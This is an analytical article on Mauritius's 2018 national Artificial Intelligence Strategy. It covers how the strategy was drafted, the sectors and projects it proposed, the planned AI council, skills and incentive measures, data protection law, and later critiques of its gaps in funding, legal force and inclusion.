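# The Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2018

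## How the strategy came to be written

The Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy is a report on how Mauritius, an island state in the Indian Ocean, could use artificial intelligence (AI) to raise growth, productivity and the quality of life. A government committee, the Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, published it in November 2018. The Working Group chose economic sectors in which it expected AI to be beneficial and proposed projects for them. According to the summary in The Commonwealth's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, the Working Group also recommended a coordinating body, the Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Council (MAIC), along with training, financial incentives and a permanent committee on ethics. In April 2026 the government launched a successor strategy with support from the United Nations Development Programme.

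The 2018 strategy has no legal force. It sets out what a committee thinks the government ought to do, and it binds nobody until someone approves funding, passes a law or creates an institution with powers of its own. Many other African strategies also lack this backing. Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, scored twenty countries and found that over half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring to it. Mauritius's own national contact point supplied an entry on the strategy, *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* (2025), to the AI policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry says the strategy lacked, among other things, a robust implementation plan, dedicated funding and clear accountability. Five years after publication, Ndlovu, Wanjiru and Sani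 (2024), in the digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative's *Digital Policy Digest, No. 2 of 2023*, were still urging the government to turn the strategy into legislation "so that it becomes binding".

### The 2018 budget

Mauritius built its economy first on sugar cane and later on manufacturing and services. By 2018 it was growing steadily but not fast. *Time to deliver*, a brief on that year's budget by the accounting firm PwC, gives an estimated growth rate of 4.1%, the same for the third year running. Digital Watch's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a summary of the report, lists falling productivity, a declining and ageing population and moderate growth among the problems the strategy was meant to address. Falling productivity is a more serious problem when the population is declining and ageing, because a country with fewer people of working age can produce more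 only if each of them produces more.

Prime Minister Pravind Jugnauth, who was also finance minister, tabled the 2018-19 budget on 14 June 2018, according to *Mauritius Government Tables National Budget* (2018), a note by the law firm Appleby. In his speech, which MBC Radio's *Budget 2018/2019* reproduces, he announced a "new growth pole" around AI, blockchain (shared digital ledgers) and financial technology. He argued that digital technology lets a small economy skip stages of industrial development that larger ones had to pass through.

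The government therefore planned to set up the MAIC, with members from the public and private sectors and foreign experts, to lead AI activity and advise ministers. A steering committee under the Prime Minister's Office would bring ministries together to digitise public services more coherently. Fifty students a year would receive scholarships to specialise in digital technologies, including AI and blockchain, and the University of Mauritius would get help to double its intake in computer science and software engineering to 240. Jugnauth also provided for coding lessons for 2,000 more primary pupils and 2,500 secondary pupils. Data centres would get a special electricity rate if they met at least the Tier 3 standard, which requires enough spare power and cooling capacity to allow maintenance without a shutdown.

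Jugnauth told parliament in June that the government was setting up an AI council, so when the Working Group recommended the council in November, it was endorsing a decision already announced. The scholarships and the larger university intake also came from the budget and so predate the strategy. Later accounts sometimes reverse this order. Connecting Africa's *Mauritius, Egypt and SA are Africa's most AI ready*, which reports the findings of a 2020 index of government readiness for AI, credits the strategy with having established the council, although the strategy could only make recommendations.

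### Seven meetings in a month

*Mauritius AI Strategy* (2025), another entry in the OECD's database, gives the fullest account of the drafting. The government set up a steering committee to oversee and coordinate specific budget measures. The Secretary to the Cabinet, the country's most senior civil servant, chaired it. Three working groups reported to the committee, including one on AI, which met seven times over a month. The Ministry of Finance and Economic Development provided logistical and administrative support. The Economic Development Board (EDB), the national investment promotion agency, acted as secretariat and wrote the report.

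This steering committee is probably the one from the budget speech, though this is an inference. Jugnauth had described a committee for digitising public services, a narrower job than supervising a plan for the whole economy, and the same speech promised a separate steering committee for financial services reforms. If the first committee did take on AI, its remit grew after the speech.

Because so many offices were involved, catalogues disagree about whose strategy it was. Hendawy and Ansari (2023), in *AI–Citizens’ relationship*, a working paper that compares the Mauritian and Egyptian strategies, list the Working Group as author, with the finance ministry's name beside it. *Mauritius AI Strategy* assigns responsibility to the Ministry of Technology, Communication and Innovation (the Ministry). *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* names the Ministry of Information Technology,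 Communication and Innovation, the same ministry under its later name. Each attribution has some basis. The exercise grew out of a budget, the finance ministry supported the meetings, and Jugnauth ran both that ministry and the government. The Ministry was responsible for technology policy and later for carrying out the strategy. The safest description is that the Working Group deliberated and the EDB drafted the text.

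The group had nine members. Ndlovu and colleagues sort them by institution:

| Affiliation | Members |
|---|---|
| Central government (Prime Minister's Office, finance ministry, the Ministry) | 4 |
| State agencies and state-owned bodies, including the EDB | 2 |
| Research and informatics | 2 |
| Academia | 1 |

Eight of the group's nine members were men, and at least six worked for the state. Ndlovu and colleagues found little involvement by the private sector. They also thought the group did not adequately include people with disabilities, migrants and linguistic minorities. By contrast, *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* lists "multiple public and private stakeholders" as the strategy's developers. The group's membership does not explain this difference, though consultation outside the meetings may account for some of it.

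The thin business presence mattered because the strategy relied heavily on private firms to invest in AI, yet those firms had little part in deciding what was worth investing in. The narrow membership may also have helped, since a small group of officials who report to the head of the civil service can quickly settle what the ministries will accept. Ndlovu and colleagues rated the strategy high on political viability because the political elite supported it. They had less evidence about the wider public. They found hardly any survey data, so they guessed that people would probably support projects that improved their lives.

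Nine people met seven times to prepare the strategy. Jugnauth later said that they had concentrated on matching existing and new AI applications to sectors that might benefit, and on the conditions AI would need to become established. Well-informed people could reasonably do this in a month by surveying what other countries were doing, pooling what they knew about local industry and agreeing on a list of candidates.

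The Working Group could hardly establish whether its proposals would work. Ndlovu and colleagues, who reviewed the strategy, found no technical assessment. They wanted an inventory of the country's existing AI capabilities, a review of its skills and its tolerance for risk, and an analysis of its competitors. Jugnauth spoke of a "diagnostic of the local situation", but whatever work the Working Group did on this left these gaps. The reviewers also found no discussion of how AI would affect employment, competition or taxation, and as of August 2023, where their information ends, the government had released no detailed budget for the strategy. Estimating the cost of a project in farming or health care requires data from the organisations that would run it, and the Working Group had little time to collect such data in a month. The proposals are best read as informed suggestions about where to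 look first.

### The World AI Show

The report became public around the time of a trade conference, the World AI Show and an accompanying Blockchain Summit, which ran from 28 to 30 November 2018 at a resort hotel in Balaclava, on the north-west coast. The Ministry organised the events with the EDB and Trescon, an events company that had already staged the show in Dubai, Amsterdam and Mumbai. The Mauritian minister told the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, that year that the purpose was to raise awareness of emerging technologies. About 500 people came, according to Defi Media's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a local press report. Sophia, a humanoid robot from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, greeted them in Mauritian Creole.

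Jugnauth told the opening session that the Working Group was preparing a roadmap for AI and that experts would peer-review the first copy during the conference. Defi Media does not name the reviewers or describe their comments. The report's date of November 2018 left at most two days for revisions, which suggests that the review changed little. The overlap between the review and the report's date may explain why some later sources give a different date. Hadebe and Chetty (2025), in *Decoding Mauritius’ National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, put the launch in "2018/2019", and *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024), an academic survey, gives 2019. Hendawy and Ansari, who cite the document page by page, date it to November 2018.

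The EDB also signed a memorandum of understanding with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, at the show. According to FF News' *World AI Show Made Its Mark as the Biggest AI Show Series*, under the memorandum the EDB would give Huawei a place on its strategy committee for information and communications technology and endorse it as a partner able to help formulate AI strategies. The EDB thus offered one large supplier a say in later AI strategy in the same week that the government presented a plan the EDB had written with little private-sector involvement.

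Sarvapali Ramchurn, a Mauritian-born professor of AI at the University of Southampton who attended the conference, told Defi Media that the country might need about 15 years to implement AI fully and compete with China and the United States. He said this would require qualified people, data in the right form and knowledge of the country's particular needs.

### Dates elsewhere in Africa

According to Hendawy and Ansari, Canada published the first national AI strategy in March 2017. Mauritius followed about twenty months later. *Empowering Africa* (2024), another academic survey, identifies Mauritius as the first African country with such a strategy. To test that claim, it helps to distinguish appointing a task force from publishing a strategy. A government that appoints a task force has asked for advice and may wait years before adopting any, whereas outsiders can read a published strategy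 and hold the government to it, even if no court would enforce it.

Kenya started more than three months before the Mauritian budget. Its minister for information and communications technology set up a task force on AI and distributed ledgers on 28 February 2018, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Distributed Ledgers Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Kondo (2018) reported in *Blockchain taskforce ready with report* that the task force had a 192-page report ready by 21 November but had not yet given it to the minister or the public. The task force handed it over on 25 July 2019. Korir (2019), reporting for the Kenyan ministry, described it as recommendations on how to develop a roadmap for the next fifteen years, and the minister said that Kenyans could comment before the report went to parliament. Kenya did not adopt a national AI strategy until 2025.

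Tunisia was also working on a strategy in early 2018. Its Secretary of State for Research created a task force and a steering committee to design it, and ANPR's *National AI Strategy*, a notice from the national research promotion agency, invited people to a workshop on 20 April about the proposed method. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, still listed Tunisia as "task force announced".

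Among the other countries with a finished strategy, Egypt comes closest to Mauritius in date. Hendawy and Ansari date Egypt's strategy to July 2021, and TechCabal's *Are African governments ready for Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) also puts its launch in the middle of that year. Other sources give earlier dates, perhaps because they count from a decision or an announcement rather than from publication. The table compares the dates in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study with information up to April 2026, with dates from other sources, including *Ethical Horizons*, an overview of African AI policy.

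| Country | Date in the OECD case study | Other dates |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 2018 | 2019 (*Machine Intelligence in Africa*) |
| Egypt | 2020 | 2019 (Connecting Africa); July 2021 (Hendawy and Ansari) |
| Rwanda | 2022 | 2023 (*Machine Intelligence in Africa*) |
| Tunisia | 2022 | 2021 (*Ethical Horizons*) |
| Benin | 2023 | 2018 (*Ethical Horizons*) |
| Algeria | 2024 | 2021 (*Ethical Horizons*) |
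| Kenya | 2025 | |

Judging by the available dates, Mauritius was very likely the first African country to publish a national AI strategy. The only conflicting date is 2018 for Benin's strategy, which is probably a mistake. The OECD dates Benin's strategy to 2023, and in February 2022 TechCabal counted Mauritius and Egypt as the only African countries with an official one. Even if the 2018 date is correct, Mauritius was among the first.

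However, Mauritius was less far ahead of Kenya than the documents' labels suggest. Appointed groups produced both documents, which consisted of recommendations and were complete or nearly so in November 2018. The Kenyan task force had spent about nine months on its report. Mauritius published first and called the result a national strategy, while Kenya treated its report as advice towards one.

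## The priority sectors and the projects proposed for them

The Working Group planned to introduce AI in two stages. According to Digital Watch, the government would begin with pilot projects in several sectors to show that AI was workable and beneficial. In the medium to long term, AI would become a pillar of the economy and contribute significantly to growth and social well-being.

Starting small makes sense for a country with limited money. A pilot in one factory or hospital department costs relatively little and soon shows whether the existing records are good enough and whether staff find the system useful. Wanjiru and Sani, in their analysis of the strategy for Paradigm Initiative, also suggested that the government could concentrate on AI projects with near-term economic benefits, such as more efficient public services.

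Deciding which pilots to expand is harder, because officials need to set a standard in advance and be willing to drop projects that miss it. None of the published summaries mentions such a standard. Digital Watch describes the pilots as a way to build national momentum, which suggests the Working Group saw them partly as publicity. The plan for moving from one stage to the next was also unfinished, since the proposed MAIC would still have to define a roadmap with the EDB.

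### Which sectors the strategy covered

Published summaries of the strategy give different lists of sectors. The table compares the OECD's entry *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* with three others.

| Sector | OECD entry | Digital Watch | The Commonwealth | *Empowering Africa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agriculture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
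| Financial technology | Yes | Yes | Start-up funding and rules only | Yes |
| Transport | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ocean economy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Energy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public services | As a general aim | Yes | Yes | No |

*Empowering Africa* identifies manufacturing, health, financial technology (fintech) and agriculture as the strategy's specific focus, and treats the ocean economy and energy as extensions. Some of the other differences probably come from classification, since a summary could list a port project under transport or the ocean economy. The strategy most likely covered all eight sectors but gave more attention to the first four.

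Jugnauth gave a longer list at the World AI Show where, according to Defi Media, he also spoke of applying AI and blockchain to supply chains, emergency management, smart cities and education. Adams (2022), in *AI in Africa*, a brief for the Africa Policy Research Institute, compares the strategy's uses of AI with those in a later blueprint for the whole continent. The blueprint's list includes education and climate change, but Adams does not specify which of its items Mauritius shared. Tourism is one of the country's main industries, but it is on none of these lists.

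According to the OECD entry, the strategy also includes a SWOT analysis of each of its six sectors. Such an analysis lists a sector's internal strengths and weaknesses and its external opportunities and threats. None of the published summaries reproduces the entries for any sector. The OECD entry gives only national problems, and of these, limited digital infrastructure, little AI expertise and scarce resources would count as weaknesses. The entry also describes other countries as racing to bring AI into their economies, which would count as a threat.

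Such general points could apply to almost any sector, so they would not have helped the Working Group choose between sectors. A SWOT analysis also does not weight its entries, so the group would have needed estimates of costs and benefits to rank, for example, health above transport. Energy and public services are not among the OECD entry's six sectors, and the strategy may have proposed projects for them without any SWOT analysis.

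### The proposals sector by sector

According to the Commonwealth's summary, the strategy aimed to make manufacturing more efficient and competitive. This aim fits the national problem of falling productivity. *Empowering Africa*, in a general account of AI in industry, describes self-learning systems that monitor and correct production to reduce delays and defects. Other systems predict demand and schedule production to match. These work well only if a manufacturer and its suppliers all have the technology and cooperate, and the survey found that only the largest and richest firms were at the forefront. Smaller Mauritian manufacturers would probably have needed help to take part.

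In health care and biotechnology, the Working Group hoped that AI would let Mauritius skip earlier stages of development. The summaries do not name a particular disease, hospital or project. The country's ageing population was one likely reason for choosing this sector. Jugnauth mentioned diagnosis as a possible use of AI. A diagnostic program can compare a patient's latest results with their medical history and flag small changes for a doctor to investigate. This requires detailed medical records, and patients must trust the health service to protect those records.

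The fintech proposals are hard to distinguish from general support for the industry, because the summaries mention funding for start-ups and changes to outdated rules but no specific AI project. A panel at the World AI Show described one possible use of AI: software that helps financial institutions prevent fraud and assess customers more accurately. Dev Hurkoo, managing director of the Mauritian firm Rogers Capital, told the same panel that the country's financial sector had been adapting to new technology. If so, the rules may have been a bigger obstacle than a lack of pilot projects.

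The Commonwealth's summary lists agriculture as "agro-industry", a term that covers crop processing as well as farming. The summaries again name no specific project, but speakers at the World AI Show discussed sugar cane in enough detail for the worked example below.

The proposals for the ocean economy were more specific. This sector, which includes ports, shipping and fishing, accounted for over 10% of gross domestic product, according to *Machine Intelligence in Africa*. The strategy suggested investing in a maritime "Internet of Things", a network of connected sensors on ships, buoys or port equipment. *Empowering Africa* adds smart ports and traffic management. A port might use data on ships' positions to predict when they will arrive and assign berths accordingly. The sensors are not AI, but they would have to be installed first because a prediction program would need their data.

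The strategy mentions land transport only briefly. At the World AI Show, Jorge Sebastiao of Huawei presented techniques for safe driving and for predicting crashes in Dubai, but this was a supplier's presentation, not a proposal by the Working Group. AI is also commonly used to control traffic and reduce congestion, and *Empowering Africa* forecast that this would become practical in the medium term.

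The stated goal for energy was to reduce carbon dioxide emissions through better energy management. One way is to install smart meters, which report electricity use in real time, and to forecast demand and the output of wind turbines. The grid operator can then keep fewer fuel-burning power stations running in reserve.

Sarvapali Ramchurn, the Southampton professor, also thought Mauritius should begin with its scarce resources. He suggested water and electricity distribution, disaster response and social care for the ageing population, but warned that the solutions might not rest entirely on AI. Of these, only electricity clearly matches a proposal in the summaries. Water and disaster response would have been reasonable candidates for a small island that is exposed to cyclones and has to manage its own reservoirs.

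In public services, the best-documented proposals concern tax payment and land registration, and both relied on blockchain. Some better-known ideas for AI in government come instead from a broader 2018 plan for digital technology, which the Commonwealth's *Digital Mauritius 2030 Strategic Plan* summarises. The broader plan called for AI in the public service, chatbots on government websites to answer questions at any hour, and wider use of InfoHighway, a platform through which public and private agencies share data. The two plans overlapped, and both included the MAIC. A government chatbot is therefore weak evidence that officials were following the AI strategy in particular.

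### The blockchain projects

According to the Commonwealth's summary, three of the proposed projects used blockchain, for paying taxes, registering land and managing health insurance. Each new block of entries in a blockchain includes a code calculated from the previous block. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match, and others who share the ledger can detect the change.

AI finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions or sort cases. In a land registry, blockchain could make it hard to secretly change the record of a past sale, but it would not correct an entry that was wrong from the start. An AI program could flag new sales that resemble earlier frauds. The government could build either without the other.

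Wanjiru and Sani describe the land registration and health insurance projects as "AI powered". The Commonwealth's version is more likely to be right, because it lists the technology for each project, whereas Wanjiru and Sani apply one label to a group of proposals. The Working Group may have wanted to combine the two technologies, but the summaries do not describe such a design.

The grouping probably began with the budget, which had already put AI in the same growth pole as blockchain and fintech, as Defi Media's *Budget 2018-19* (2018) reported. The Working Group was part of the arrangements for carrying out that budget, so it had little reason to treat AI alone. The November conference also paired AI with blockchain, and Jugnauth spoke there of one roadmap for both. There was also a practical argument for the grouping, since AI programs need digital records, and projects to digitise tax,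 land and insurance records could supply them.

However, the grouping makes progress on AI harder to judge. If the government had completed all three blockchain projects, it could have reported success under the AI strategy without putting any AI system into use.

### A worked example: forecasting the sugar-cane harvest

Suraj Dixit, founder of the Indian company Nubesol, told the World AI Show that inaccurate forecasts of the sugar cane supply could raise the industry's costs. A mill that expects too much cane pays for workers and lorries it does not need, and if it expects too little, cut cane may spoil before it is processed. In a SWOT analysis, poor forecasts would be a weakness and better forecasting technology an opportunity.

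Dixit proposed using radar on satellites or aircraft to estimate the cane harvest. The radar sends microwaves towards the ground and measures what bounces back, which depends partly on the height, density and moisture of the crop. Radar works at night and through cloud. A program could learn from past seasons how a field's radar readings relate to the weight of cane it later produced, then estimate the coming harvest from new readings.

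To train such a program, the project team would need field boundaries, planting dates, weather records and several years of harvest weights for the same fields. Ramchurn said the data must come in the right form, at the right frequency and from the right sources. Growers and mills would hold much of this information, and some of it could reveal a farmer's income. The strategy had no actionable plan for data protection, so Wanjiru and Sani recommended that the Working Group make one for each proposed application.

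The table sets out what the project would need beside what the strategy provided, according to the published accounts.

| Element | What the cane project would need | What the strategy provided |
|---|---|---|
| SWOT entry | Poor forecasts as a weakness, radar as an opportunity | A SWOT analysis of agriculture, which the summaries do not reproduce |
| Project | A forecast of each mill's supply before the harvest | A general proposal to use AI in agro-industry |
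| Data | Radar readings and field-by-field harvest records | A recommendation to consider policies on open data |
| Responsible body | One organisation with access to growers' and mills' records | The MAIC, as coordinator for all sectors |
| Money | A budget for data, staff and several seasons of testing | General incentives, but no dedicated funding |
| Measure of success | A smaller forecasting error than the current method gives | Monitoring of social and economic effects by the MAIC, with no published target for cane |

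The strategy therefore supplied a sector, a general purpose and a coordinator. Someone else would have had to design the project, obtain the data and find the money. The government's later records do not establish the cost either. The OECD's database lists the availability of budget information for *Mauritius AI Strategy* as "Don't know".

Dixit said that a 10% improvement in cane yields could free 12,000 acres for other crops. This assumes that growers keep total output the same. They would then need about 9% less land, so the figure implies roughly 132,000 acres under cane. The forecasts would raise yields only if growers used the radar readings to find weak fields early and then watered, fertilised or replanted them. The project team should therefore judge the forecasts by their accuracy and test separately whether farmers who receive the readings get higher yields.

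A fair test would also take time. The team could first train the program on older seasons and check its predictions against a more recent harvest left out of the training data. After that, each annual harvest would provide one new test. Even a pilot that started in time for the 2019 harvest would have produced only three live results by the end of 2021, and one unusual season of drought or cyclones could have distorted them.

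## The proposed council, skills programme and ethical safeguards

A project such as the cane forecast needed an organisation to run it, people able to build it, money and clear rules on data. The Working Group's remaining recommendations addressed these needs with a council, a training programme, financial incentives for firms, several changes to the law and a permanent committee on ethics.

### The council

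Jugnauth had already promised the MAIC in the June budget, so the Working Group had to work out what the council would do. *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* gives it ten members. According to Digital Watch, they would come from government and business and include foreign experts. Neither source gives the number of seats for each group. If the council had included one specialist for each of the eight sectors, two seats would have been left for ministries and foreign experts.

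The council would steer projects, measure their social and economic effects, and help ministries, companies and researchers work together. The OECD's *AI in Mauritius*, an older database page, describes much the same work but assigns it to a "task force", probably an earlier name for the council.

The council would also draw up a roadmap with the EDB. This offered some continuity, because the EDB had written the strategy and knew the potential investors. But the EDB's main job is to attract companies to Mauritius, and here it would help decide which projects deserved public support. The EDB had also just promised Huawei a place on its technology committee. The council would have needed rules on conflicts of interest, particularly if its business members could apply for the grants described below.

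Measuring social and economic effects would probably have been the hardest part of the council's work. To find out whether an AI system had made a factory more productive, the council would have needed output figures from before the system was installed, and ideally figures from a similar factory without one. Otherwise it could have mistaken a good year for the effect of AI. It would therefore have needed staff and access to company records before each project began. The council would also have been evaluating projects it had steered, which would have given its members a reason to report success. An auditor or a university could have done the evaluation instead, but the published summaries mention no such arrangement.

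The strategy gave the council responsibilities without the means to meet them. It came with no dedicated funding, and the summaries describe no power to approve spending, stop a failing project or make anyone hand over data. The government never gave the council a legal basis, according to an interview in the Mauritian newspaper L'Express. Sugar mills, for example, could therefore have refused a request for their harvest records.

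A body can have authority without a law behind it. The Working Group reported to a committee chaired by the Secretary to the Cabinet, and ministries have good reason to cooperate with a body he supports. The Working Group may have expected the council to have his support too. However, such authority lasts only while senior officials remain interested, and it has less influence on private companies.

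Egypt formed its council before it published a strategy. Its National Council for Artificial Intelligence was formed in 2019, according to *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024), and Hendawy and Ansari list that council as the author of the strategy Egypt published in 2021. The body that wrote the Egyptian plan was therefore already in place to carry it out. In Mauritius, a temporary group wrote a plan for a council that had not yet met, and the group's members had no continuing duty to see the plan through.

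### The skills programme

Training had the clearest timetable in the strategy. The table is based on The Commonwealth's summary, which gives dates for only some of the measures.

| Time horizon | Measure |
|---|---|
| Short term | Bring in foreign experts |
| Medium term | Open an AI campus for about 100 students, teaching a specially designed course with help from Mauritian universities and experts from abroad |
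| Not clearly stated | Review the elective modules that universities already offer |
| Not clearly stated | Make programming and coding compulsory in all subjects |
| Not clearly stated | Invest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, national training programmes and lifelong learning |

The order is sensible, since a country with few AI specialists also has few people who can train more. Foreign experts could start the first pilots and then help to teach at the campus. But Mauritius could lose their knowledge when their contracts end. To prevent this, the government could require each expert to work with Mauritian staff who would later take over the system.

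The campus was small, even for Mauritius. Doubling the University of Mauritius's computing intake, as promised in the budget, already meant about 120 extra places a year. The Commonwealth's summary does not specify whether the campus would admit 100 students a year or hold 100 in total. If it held 100 on a two-year course, about 50 would graduate each year, or roughly six for each of the eight sectors. That might be enough to staff a few pilots but not to make AI a pillar of the economy, so the government would still have depended on the universities for most of its specialists.

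Compulsory coding would have reached many more people than updating existing elective modules. A nurse or an accountant who has written a few simple programs can more easily notice that records are incomplete or that a result looks wrong. But universities would have needed coding teachers for every faculty, and companies and ministries wanted to hire from the same small group of people. Updating the electives was cheaper because a university could do it with the staff and buildings it had.

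Science education in schools takes longest to have an effect. A child who started secondary school in 2019 would not finish a degree until the late 2020s. Lifelong learning could help sooner because it reaches people who already have jobs. An ageing country with a shrinking population also has to rely more on the workers it has.

Hendawy and Ansari criticised the strategy for training employees and specialists while ignoring the public. Egypt's strategy, by comparison, called for courses accessible to people with little or no formal education. The criticism is a little too strong, because Digital Watch lists awareness campaigns to increase public trust and AI literacy among the Mauritian strategy's focus areas. Still, Hendawy and Ansari quote passages of the strategy on chatbots and other AI tools for dealing with citizens, and some of the intended users would have needed practical help.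 A retired person may learn from an awareness campaign that a government chatbot exists without learning how to use it.

### Incentives for companies

The Working Group expected private firms to make much of the investment. The Commonwealth's summary lists matching grants, tax credits, other fiscal incentives, equity finance and training grants, all intended to support start-ups in AI and fintech. It also mentions the investment of profits in AI, which presumably means that firms would get some reward for reinvesting their profits.

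These incentives suit different companies. With a matching grant, the government adds money to what a company spends on a project. The company still risks its own money, so it has a reason to choose the project carefully. A tax credit reduces the company's tax bill. Suppose a company spends 1 million rupees on an AI system and the government offers a credit of 20%. A profitable manufacturer that owes 500,000 rupees in tax saves the full 200,000. A loss-making start-up that owes no tax saves nothing, unless the government pays the credit in cash or lets the company use it in a later year.

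Equity finance suits start-ups better because the investor buys a share of the company, which does not have to repay the money if the business fails. If the state invests, officials have to judge which companies are likely to succeed, and taxpayers bear part of the loss when those judgements are wrong. Hendawy and Ansari found that Mauritius had done less well than Egypt in venture capital for AI since 2012, and that both were far behind the rest of the world. This shortage of private money is an argument for public equity finance, but it may also mean that investors saw few Mauritian companies worth backing. In that case, training and research would have had to come first.

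The published accounts give no rates or limits for any of these incentives. This matters most for tax credits, because without a limit, a finance ministry cannot know their cost in advance. It depends on how many companies claim the credits and how much those companies spend. Diallo and colleagues report that Egypt's strategy, by contrast, allocated $318 million, although this was for digital transformation projects in general and AI would have received only part of it.

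Some of the support may have existed already. Hendawy and Ansari quote a passage in the strategy about research grants for non-governmental organisations and publicly funded bodies, which could apply jointly with universities or companies. Projects had to address social questions such as the integration of vulnerable groups, equal opportunities or the environment. The grants closely resemble the Social Innovation Research Grant Scheme, which Wanjiru and Sani list among the incentives Mauritius was offering by 2023. Using an existing scheme would have been quicker than creating one, since the staff and application forms were in place, but it would also have made it harder to tell how much new money the strategy had brought in.

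### Changes to the law and the ethics committee

The Working Group made five recommendations on law and ethics. According to the Commonwealth's summary, the government should speed up the Intellectual Property Bill, update old rules that held back AI, establish a permanent ethics committee and set up a special group to amend data protection law, but only "consider" policies on open data.

The rules to update included those on mobile payment, crowdfunding and crowdlending. In crowdfunding, a business raises small sums from many people, and in crowdlending those people expect repayment with interest. Both could bring money to start-ups at little cost to the treasury, so these reforms would have supported the financial incentives. Another passage in the strategy, quoted by Hendawy and Ansari, calls Mauritius a "regional pioneer" in creating a framework for fintech, and companies there were already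 working on mobile payment, online banking and automated financial advice. The rules could still have needed updating, because those that work well for a bank may not fit a website through which hundreds of people lend to a single business.

Open data means government data that anyone may download and reuse. For the cane forecast, the government could have published weather records, but growers and mills held the harvest figures. Health and insurance projects would have needed patients' records, which a government cannot simply publish. Open data would have helped most with projects on traffic, weather or energy, and less with those that depended on private information.

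Mauritius already had a law on personal information, the Data Protection Act 2017, in force since 15 January 2018. It required organisations to keep records of how they processed personal data, report breaches, assess the risks before any processing likely to cause harm, and meet set conditions before sending data abroad. According to The Commonwealth, the Act also gave people the right to see and correct their data, to have it erased or its use restricted, to object to its use, and to refuse decisions based solely on automated processing.

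The law therefore partly filled a gap that Wanjiru and Sani found in the strategy, which had no actionable plan for data protection. If a health insurer had used a program to reject claims without human review, patients would have had the right to object. The insurer would probably also have had to assess the risks before using the program, since medical records are sensitive.

It is unclear why the Working Group wanted to amend an act that had been in force for only ten months, and the published summaries do not specify the amendments. They might have helped AI developers by making it easier to reuse data collected for another purpose, or protected the public by giving people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The special group's membership would have mattered a great deal, because companies and privacy advocates would have wanted different amendments.

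Diallo and colleagues later criticised the act for giving people no right to data portability, the right to move their data from one provider to another. The researchers also considered the authorities' powers to prosecute unclear and found no defined process for keeping the law up to date. When they submitted their paper in late 2023, they had seen no amendment that dealt with these concerns.

They also claimed that the act did not regulate private firms, which is probably wrong. Digital Watch's *Mauritius’s Data Protection Act 2017* lists only personal or household use and certain exchanges between governments as exclusions. The Global CBPR Forum's *Mauritius Annex A*, a document about the country's privacy rules, says that organisations generally must register with the Data Protection Office.

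The permanent ethics committee would have dealt with questions outside data protection, such as whether a hospital should rely on a program that works less well for some patients. The summaries do not name its members, its powers or the principles it would apply. A committee that writes guidelines needs little more than expertise and time. One that reviews projects has to see them before they start and be able to delay them, and one that handles complaints needs access to records and a way to remedy problems. If none of these roles was specified, the government could have satisfied the recommendation with a committee that met occasionally and gave non-binding advice.

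The committee's relationship with the MAIC was also undecided. Egypt planned to handle ethics within its national council, according to Diallo and colleagues, and issued a charter for responsible AI in April 2023. The Mauritian proposal seems to keep the two bodies separate, which would have made it easier for the committee to criticise projects the council supported. Mauritius's national ethical guidelines, the FAIR Guidelines, followed only in April 2026.

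### The Research ICT Africa analysis

In 2025 Hadebe and Chetty assessed the strategy for Research ICT Africa, a research organisation based in Cape Town, using its Just AI Framework of Inquiry, a set of questions for judging whether an AI policy promotes justice. *Decoding Egypt's National AI Strategy through a Just AI Lens*, by Moyo and Chetty, describes the framework as covering how governments should control AI systems as well as how to make them fair. For example, a lending program might count as fair because it treats men and women with the same income alike, but still be useless to anyone without a bank account and send all its profits abroad.

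Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness* (2026) gives the reasoning behind this approach. Rules developed elsewhere may address certain technical risks but neglect development, access and power. African countries that use AI without helping to shape it risk becoming dependent on technology that does not reflect their priorities. This concern applies to the Mauritian strategy, which planned to start with foreign experts, though its campus and university reforms were attempts to reduce that dependence.

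Hadebe and Chetty argued that Mauritius must adopt six principles before it could begin inclusive development driven by AI: human rights primacy, democratic governance, economic justice, equity and inclusion, data justice, and sustainability. They considered the strategy's digital ambitions realistic, given the country's widespread internet access and advanced technology sector, and thought its recommendations fitted well with other national plans. But they objected that it concentrated on productivity and innovation and did not explicitly build rights, inclusion and sustainability into AI projects. They warned that without these, the strategy could reinforce existing inequalities.

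The Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy called for the government to enforce human rights impact assessments, which examine how a project could affect people's rights before it goes ahead. The Data Protection Act already required a narrower assessment for risky uses of personal data. A human rights assessment of a health insurance programme would also cover whether it might deny treatment to particular groups, even if the insurer stored every record securely.

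They also called for gender equity and support for disabled people in the training programme. Two years earlier, Hendawy and Ansari had counted words in the Mauritian and Egyptian strategies and found a similar lack of attention to equality.

| Words counted | Mauritius | Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 20 | 30 |
| Citizen | 10 | 9 |
| Accessible, accessibility | 1 | 4 |
| Equal, equality, inequality | 1 | 7 |

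The word "equal" appears once in the Mauritian strategy, in the passage on research grants, and "equality" never appears. Word counts are weak evidence, since they don't account for a document's length and a government can write "equality" many times without acting on it. The Working Group did consider how AI might solve social problems, and listed social inclusion, the diagnosis of disease and environmental protection among its possible uses. It paid less attention to the people whom AI services might leave out, and Hendawy and Ansari found no plan to give everyone equal access to those services.

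Hadebe and Chetty wanted standard measurements of AI's ecological footprint. The strategy's energy proposals were meant to cut carbon dioxide emissions, but AI systems also consume electricity, and the budget's special rate would make it cheaper for data centres to use more. The government would have had to count both the savings and the extra consumption to know whether AI was reducing emissions overall.

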